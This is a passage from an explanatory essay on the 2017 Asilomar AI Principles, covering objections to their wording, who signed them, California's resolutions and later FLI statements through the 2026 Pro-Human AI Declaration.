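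Lin thought cooperation would first need a common culture, which AI lacked. Doctors, lawyers and architects have required training, licenses and codes of ethics, while anyone who can write code can work on AI. He called the field "a Frankenstein-stitching together of various communities". Susan Schneider, a University of Connecticut philosopher, had a similar worry about principle 4, on research culture. In *Susan Schneider Interview* (Conn, 2017), she called it "a nice ideal" that some organizations, including governments, might not follow, though she still wanted the guidelines set out. FLI's Anthony Aguirre was more hopeful. He told Gizmodo that for a company, the benefits of joining the Partnership on AI, an industry group, might outweigh the competitive disadvantage of sharing information.

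**Value Alignment (10).** The designers of a highly autonomous system need good reason to be confident that its goals and behavior will match human values "throughout their operation", including after it learns something new. The value-learning research at the workshop was an early attempt to make this possible.

The value alignment principle doesn't specify which values count. Principle 2 lists that question as a research topic, so the attendees endorsed aligning AI with human values while agreeing that someone still had to work out which ones. Principle 11 gives a partial answer by naming dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity, but these can conflict, for example when a cultural tradition restricts somebody's freedom.

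Francesca Rossi called principle 10 "the one closest to my heart" and wanted to widen it. She thought it should also cover systems that work closely with people, including those where a human makes the final decision, because a person needs to know that the machine on their team shares their values. This would cover many more of the systems in use in 2017. It would also change the standard from human values in general to one user's values, and Lin's complaint about alignment was that some people's values are bad.

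**Capability Caution (19)** concerns how "we" should reason and requires no action. It is also one-sided, because it rules out insisting that AI will never match humans but not being certain that superintelligence will arrive in ten years.

Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the list and agreed with the literal statement, since as a scientist he opposes unjustified assumptions. "Yet this principle bothers me", he said, because he took it to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, which he thought distracted from nearer problems. He was much more worried about people losing their jobs, and about a terrorist programming an AI to kill Americans, than about an AI deciding to do so by itself. The text doesn't mention timing, so Weld was objecting to what the principle implies when read with the others in its group. That is reasonable, since the other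 four are about profound change, catastrophe, runaway self-improvement and superintelligence.

Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville wanted to go further. He argued that cryptographers assume the worst case, so safety researchers should assume that AI will become maximally capable, and if they are wrong they will still be in great shape. But this is a strong assumption about what AI can do, and the preparation takes money and attention, which was Weld's worry. Weld and Yampolskiy thus signed the same sentence with nearly opposite priorities, and the survey would have counted both as support.

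**Recursive Self-Improvement (22).** Under this principle, people may build systems that could set off an intelligence explosion, but those systems "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". The same applies to systems that copy themselves, where the danger is how many there could be.

The measures could be anything from a test after each small change, as Bas Steunebrink proposed at the workshop, to government supervision, and the text does not specify who should impose them. The words "designed to" also leave out a system built for some other purpose that turns out to be able to improve itself. It is unclear whether they cover a laboratory whose researchers use each AI to help build the next.

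**Common Good (23).** This principle, the closest on the list to a prohibition, permits developing superintelligence only in the service of "widely shared ethical ideals" and for everyone's benefit. It does not restrict who builds it, so a single company could develop superintelligence in secret and still claim to comply, as long as it meant to benefit humanity. Musk, who feared such a concentration of power, and Bostrom, who thought a large lead might allow more time for safety, could therefore both accept the wording.

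Lin considered it perhaps the most ambitious principle. If people have no common set of ethical values, someone must choose whose to follow, and he expected everyone to recommend their own.

### Objections to the wording, and two defenses

Lin had a more technical objection to principle 21, under which efforts to reduce a risk must be "commensurate" with its expected impact. He asked whether "expected impact" meant the risk's probability, the damage it could do, or expected utility, which multiplies the two. The wording suggests expected utility, and Lin thought very large numbers would "break the math".

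His example was a catastrophe with a probability of 0.000001%, or one in 100 million. If only the roughly 7.5 billion people alive in 2017 count, the expected loss is 75 lives, which would justify a modest effort. If extinction also prevents a quadrillion future people from being born, and they count equally, the expected loss is 10 million lives, and the same risk outweighs most problems governments deal with. The participants could agree on the word "commensurate" while disagreeing about whether to count future people.

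He also found a hidden consequentialism, the view that only the results of an act make it right or wrong, in principles 1 and 14. Benefiting everybody is rarely possible, so aiming to benefit "as many people as possible" may mean harming a few for the sake of the rest. Lin thought engineers naturally reason this way because they are used to numbers, and that they would miss its limits if they did not know they were doing it. The objection works against principle 14 on its own but is less convincing against the whole list, because principles 11 to 13 protect rights and liberties. However, the list does not establish which should take priority when a right stands in the way of a larger benefit.

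Aguirre defended the open wording. "We hope people will interpret it in many ways", he told Gizmodo about the goal of beneficial intelligence. He wanted developers to think about the consequences of their tools instead of only making them "better, stronger, and faster". This is a good defense of principle 1, which can be useful just by starting a conversation, but a weak one for principles 5 and 22, which are supposed to restrain people who have something to gain by ignoring them. If each developer can choose an interpretation, it is hard to show that any of them has broken the rule.

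Gizmodo noted that the principles had no penalties and no procedure for revision. Lin replied that norms influence people without "the teeth of legal punishment". His example was the Ottawa Treaty against anti-personnel landmines, which the United States had not signed but, he said, obeyed anyway because a breach would do it too much political damage. The example shows that a norm can work without a penalty, but the landmine norm covers a particular weapon whose use other countries can detect, and most of the Asilomar principles are far less specific. Lin told Conn that norms and principles were much better than nothing, but that anyone relying mainly on them for protection should expect "a rough ride".

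## Who signed the principles and how they have been judged since

FLI opened the finished principles to outside signatures in January 2017, and the number of signatories grew quickly at first. GeekWire reported more than 800 that month, and by 31 January the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk put the total at over 1,500. The Icelandic research institute IIIM, whose director had been at Asilomar, soon reported more than 2,000. Growth then slowed, with the total rising from about 3,800 in August 2018 to 5,720 in June 2023.

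The Future of Life Institute still gives the total number of signatures as 5,720, unchanged since June 2023. It seems more likely that FLI has stopped updating the counter than that nobody has signed since then, because the page still invites visitors to add their names.

Of the 5,720 people who signed the principles, 1,797 (31%) were AI or robotics researchers. Even if all of the roughly 160 conference attendees signed, they would make up less than 3% of the list. The other signatories had no chance to amend the text.

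Supporters have sometimes overstated the standing of the second group. FLI lists them as "other endorsers", and its newsletter of February 2017 invited "concerned citizens" to sign. The California legislators who cited the same figures in 2023 described all 3,923 as "leaders in government, industry, and academia". In 2018, FLI itself referred to "more than 3,800 other AI researchers and experts", although an old tally on its page shows 1,200 researchers and 2,342 others. FLI says it checks signatures on its letters by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review them. These checks can catch a false name but do not establish that a signatory is an expert.

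The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) lists signatories including Demis Hassabis, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, Ray Kurzweil, Stephen Hawking, Jeff Dean of Google, Tom Gruber of Apple and Anthony Romero, the head of the American Civil Liberties Union. FLI also claimed the support of research leaders at Facebook and OpenAI but did not name them there. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Mustafa Suleyman, who all spoke at Asilomar, do not appear in the announcement, but it names only eleven people, so their absence is not evidence that they refused to sign.

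The principles' 5,720 signatures are few by the standards of the Future of Life Institute (FLI). The institute's *FLI Open Letters* lists 11,251 for the research letter that came out of Puerto Rico and 34,378 for a letter of the same year against autonomous weapons. A letter with one demand is easier to publicize than a list of 23 principles, so the comparison is weak evidence of how many people agreed with each document.

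### California's two resolutions

In April 2018 Kevin Kiley, a member of the California State Assembly, introduced a resolution supporting all 23 principles. Kiley told Techwire that advances in AI would "shake the foundations of just about every policy area". He also cited signatories including Musk, Hawking and the heads of AI at Facebook, Google and Apple.

Open States' *ACR 215* (2018) lists 73 sponsors for the resolution, committee votes of 10–0 and 5–0, and a Senate vote of 39–0 on 30 August. FLI announced that the State of California had endorsed the principles, and Anthony Aguirre called this "a historic step".

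A California resolution expresses the legislature's opinion but does not have the force of law and never goes to the governor, according to Capitol Weekly. This one required no changes from companies or state agencies. FLI acknowledged that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations". The unanimous vote is weak evidence of commitment, because legislators could support the resolution without giving anything up or requiring anything of anyone else. Kiley hoped it would reinforce California's "competitive edge", which is a different aim from getting competitors to cooperate.

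Another Assembly member, Josh Hoover, introduced a nearly identical resolution, ACR 96, in June 2023. Its only instruction was for the Assembly's chief clerk to send copies to Hoover. The Assembly adopted it by 74 votes to 0 on 14 August, and nine days later the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee, where it stayed. CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023) lists it as "Failed", and LegiScan's *Legislative Research* lists it as dead. AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as enacted on 30 November 2024. That appears to be a mistake, since the bill history contains no Senate vote and the legislative session ended on that date.

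*ACR 96* (2023), a staff analysis that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared for the Assembly hearing, says that six years amounts to "several lifetimes" in technology but that the principles are as relevant as ever. It also says that the measure does not specifically address the threat of human extinction, which AI company heads had warned about that May. Yet principle 21, which the analysis reproduces in full a page earlier, covers "catastrophic or existential risks". The analysis also describes the principles as putting people's wellbeing ahead of corporate profits, which the list never mentions. The principles' broad wording helped them pass at Asilomar, but it also let later readers find their own concerns in them.

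The same analysis lists several ordinary bills from that session. Unlike the resolution, one of them set a task and a deadline. It would have required the state's technology department to inventory every high-risk automated decision system used by state agencies.

### The pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) used principle 20 to criticize AI companies. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) quotes the principle, which holds that people should plan for and manage advanced AI with care and resources to match its importance, and then says that "this level of planning and management is not happening". FLI accused the laboratories of being in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their creators could not understand or reliably control. It asked them to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and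 said governments should impose a moratorium if they would not.

This is the clearest later judgment on the principles from the people who organized them. FLI still described the list as "widely-endorsed" and did not suggest that principle 20 was wrong, but it complained that the companies had not followed it. FLI no longer relied on their good intentions and called for new regulators, outside audits, tracking of large pools of computing power and liability for harm. It wrote that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", several of whom had voted on the principles in 2017.

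According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), FLI's staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio and Russell. The other signatories saw it only when FLI asked them to sign. Bengio's and Russell's help suggests that they shared FLI's alarm about the companies, but it is not evidence of what they thought of the conference.

FLI also explained in the FAQ why cooperation had failed. It believed that the companies would like to pause but might feel pressure from competitors to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would remove that pressure. Principle 5 does not cover this situation. To show that scientists had managed a pause before, FLI cited the 1975 Asilomar meeting on DNA rather than its own 2017 conference.

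Principle 5 is worded so loosely that it is hard to tell whether any signatory broke it. Musk, for example, signed the principles and the pause letter, then launched an AI company, xAI, a few months after the letter. Adding a competitor made coordination harder, but it did not plainly violate anything he had signed.

### What the company heads would sign

Altman did not sign the pause letter and complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023). In May he signed a one-sentence statement from another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety. The signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune pointed out that this 22-word statement was hardly more nuanced than the pause letter.

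The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* required less of him, because a company head could agree that the danger was grave and still continue training the next model. Hassabis, Amodei, Bengio and DeepMind's Shane Legg, all speakers at Asilomar, also signed it, as did Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI.

DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* reported that Yann LeCun did not sign the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. He was probably the Facebook research leader whom FLI and Kiley counted among the supporters of the Asilomar principles. If so, he was not necessarily inconsistent. Principle 21 requires efforts in proportion to a risk's expected impact, so someone who thinks the chance of extinction is negligible can accept it and do almost nothing. The 2023 statement does not allow this, because it sets the priority at the level of nuclear war.

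### From conditions to a prohibition

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. More than 700 people had signed at the launch, according to SpaceDaily's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), and the total later passed 134,000.

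The statement is compatible with principle 23 but much stricter. A company could decide for itself whether it met the 2017 condition, but under the 2025 conditions other people must be satisfied before development can go ahead. FLI does not specify how many scientists make a consensus or how to measure public support, so a determined opponent could always argue that neither condition had been met.

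Many of the new supporters came from outside AI. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon alongside Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. FLI's press release for the launch, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), also lists Bengio and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who both attended Asilomar and signed the principles.

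Altman had said a month before the launch that superintelligence might arrive within five years. Tegmark responded that companies should not pursue it without a regulatory framework, and Aguirre called their path "wildly out of step with what the public wants", SpaceDaily reported. Harrison Dupré's *Steves Unite* opened with a similar complaint, that nobody developing these systems had asked humanity "if this is OK". FLI had also not consulted the public in 2017, when it put the principles to a vote of its guests.

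### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

FLI's next list of principles, in March 2026, was longer and much harder on AI companies. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which FLI presents among its open letters, contains 33 short statements, some of which reuse the language of Asilomar.

| Subject | Asilomar AI Principles, 2017 | Pro-Human AI Declaration, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Handing decisions to AI | Humans should choose how and whether to do it (16) | The same wording, under the heading "Human Control Is Non-Negotiable" |
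| Harm | It should be possible to find out why it happened (7) | It should be possible to find out why, and who is responsible |
| Wealth from AI | Share it broadly (15) | Share it broadly, avoid monopolies and refuse bailouts |
| Developers | "Stakeholders in the moral implications" of their systems (9) | Legally liable, with criminal penalties for some executives |
| Self-improving systems | Strict safety and control measures (22) | No systems that can improve themselves autonomously or self-replicate |
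| Superintelligence | Only for shared ideals and everyone's benefit (23) | A ban until there is scientific consensus and public support |

Principle 2 left the legal and ethical status of AI open as a topic for research. The 2026 declaration states that AI must not have legal personhood and that nobody should design a system that would deserve it. The declaration has no counterpart to the principles about research funding, contact with policy-makers and trust among developers. Those were requests to a research community, while most of the new demands would require legislation.

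The supporters changed along with the demands. The organizations behind the declaration include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Institute for Family Studies, but none of the large AI companies. Bengio heads the list of individual supporters, which also includes Russell, Tegmark, Aguirre and Moshe Vardi, another Asilomar speaker. But agreement among AI researchers was no longer the main argument. The declaration's website instead displays a poll of 1,004 likely voters, 69% of whom wanted a ban on superintelligence until somebody proves it safe. A web poll published by campaigners is limited evidence, though it includes people who were not invited to Asilomar.

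### The case against the principles

The most thorough scholarly criticism comes from Blue and Hogan, writing in the *Journal of Digital Social Research* in December 2024. They consider the principles worth examining because so many wealthy and powerful people signed them. Blue and Hogan place the 2017 conference in a tradition that began with the biologists' meeting of 1975, in which experts agree on rules among themselves and thereby contain public controversy. They argue that the principles set the agenda for longtermism, kept the public out of policy-making and strengthened industry's control over the governance of AI. (Longtermism is the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's choices.)

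The charge about the agenda is partly right. FLI put its own concerns about superintelligence into the drafts, and getting respected researchers to endorse them in public made them easier to raise elsewhere. But 18 of the 23 principles are about research and ethics more generally, including privacy, court decisions and autonomous weapons. Fear of extinction also doesn't require longtermism, since someone who expects superintelligence within a few decades can worry about it purely for the sake of people already alive.

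The charge that the public was left out is the strongest of the three. An invitation-only meeting wrote rules about matters that affect everyone, and people outside could only sign the result. In 2017 Hibbard made a related point about ambiguity in the principles. Principle 17, for example, requires those in control of advanced AI to respect the processes on which a healthy society depends, but people disagree about what a healthy society is. Hibbard argued that unless AI is transparent, the public has to trust "technology elites" to resolve such ambiguities reasonably, and that history has many examples of misplaced trust. FLI never explicitly conceded the argument, but by 2025 it was demanding public support as a condition for building superintelligence.

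The evidence on industry control is more mixed. Company researchers had a large share of the program, and the principles gave their employers good publicity without imposing any penalties. The companies would have gained a great deal if legislators had accepted the principles as a substitute for regulation. But in California, the obvious place to look for this, legislators were considering binding AI bills in the same session as the second resolution. FLI later campaigned for liability and government oversight, which counts against the idea that the principles were a scheme to protect the industry. Companies could still have benefited while voluntary principles seemed a reasonable response, but it is difficult to know whether stricter rules would otherwise have come sooner.

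### How much the principles influenced

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) usually defends the principles by saying that they came early and shaped what followed. It describes them as "broadly recognized as formative to many subsequent AI ethics and governance efforts", but doesn't name any of these efforts. The principles did come early, though they were not the first.

The principles' influence on later lists is harder to demonstrate. Blue and Hogan cite two surveys that compare many such documents, Jobin and colleagues' *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019) and Fjeld and colleagues' *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Comparisons like these can show that lists share themes, but not who borrowed from whom. FLI had condensed its own drafts from existing reports, so a later list that also calls for privacy and transparency may have drawn on the same reports. Demonstrating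 influence would require copied wording or an acknowledgment from the later list's drafters.

The California resolutions contain all 23 principles, and the Pro-Human AI Declaration also contains wording copied from them. The resolutions are a case of outside adoption, although they had no legal effect, while the declaration comes from FLI's own circle. Even FLI did not always treat its list as the leading authority. In the pause letter, it demanded that AI systems be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt" and cited the AI principles of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, as a legal precedent, although principle 6 of its own list also requires systems to be safe.
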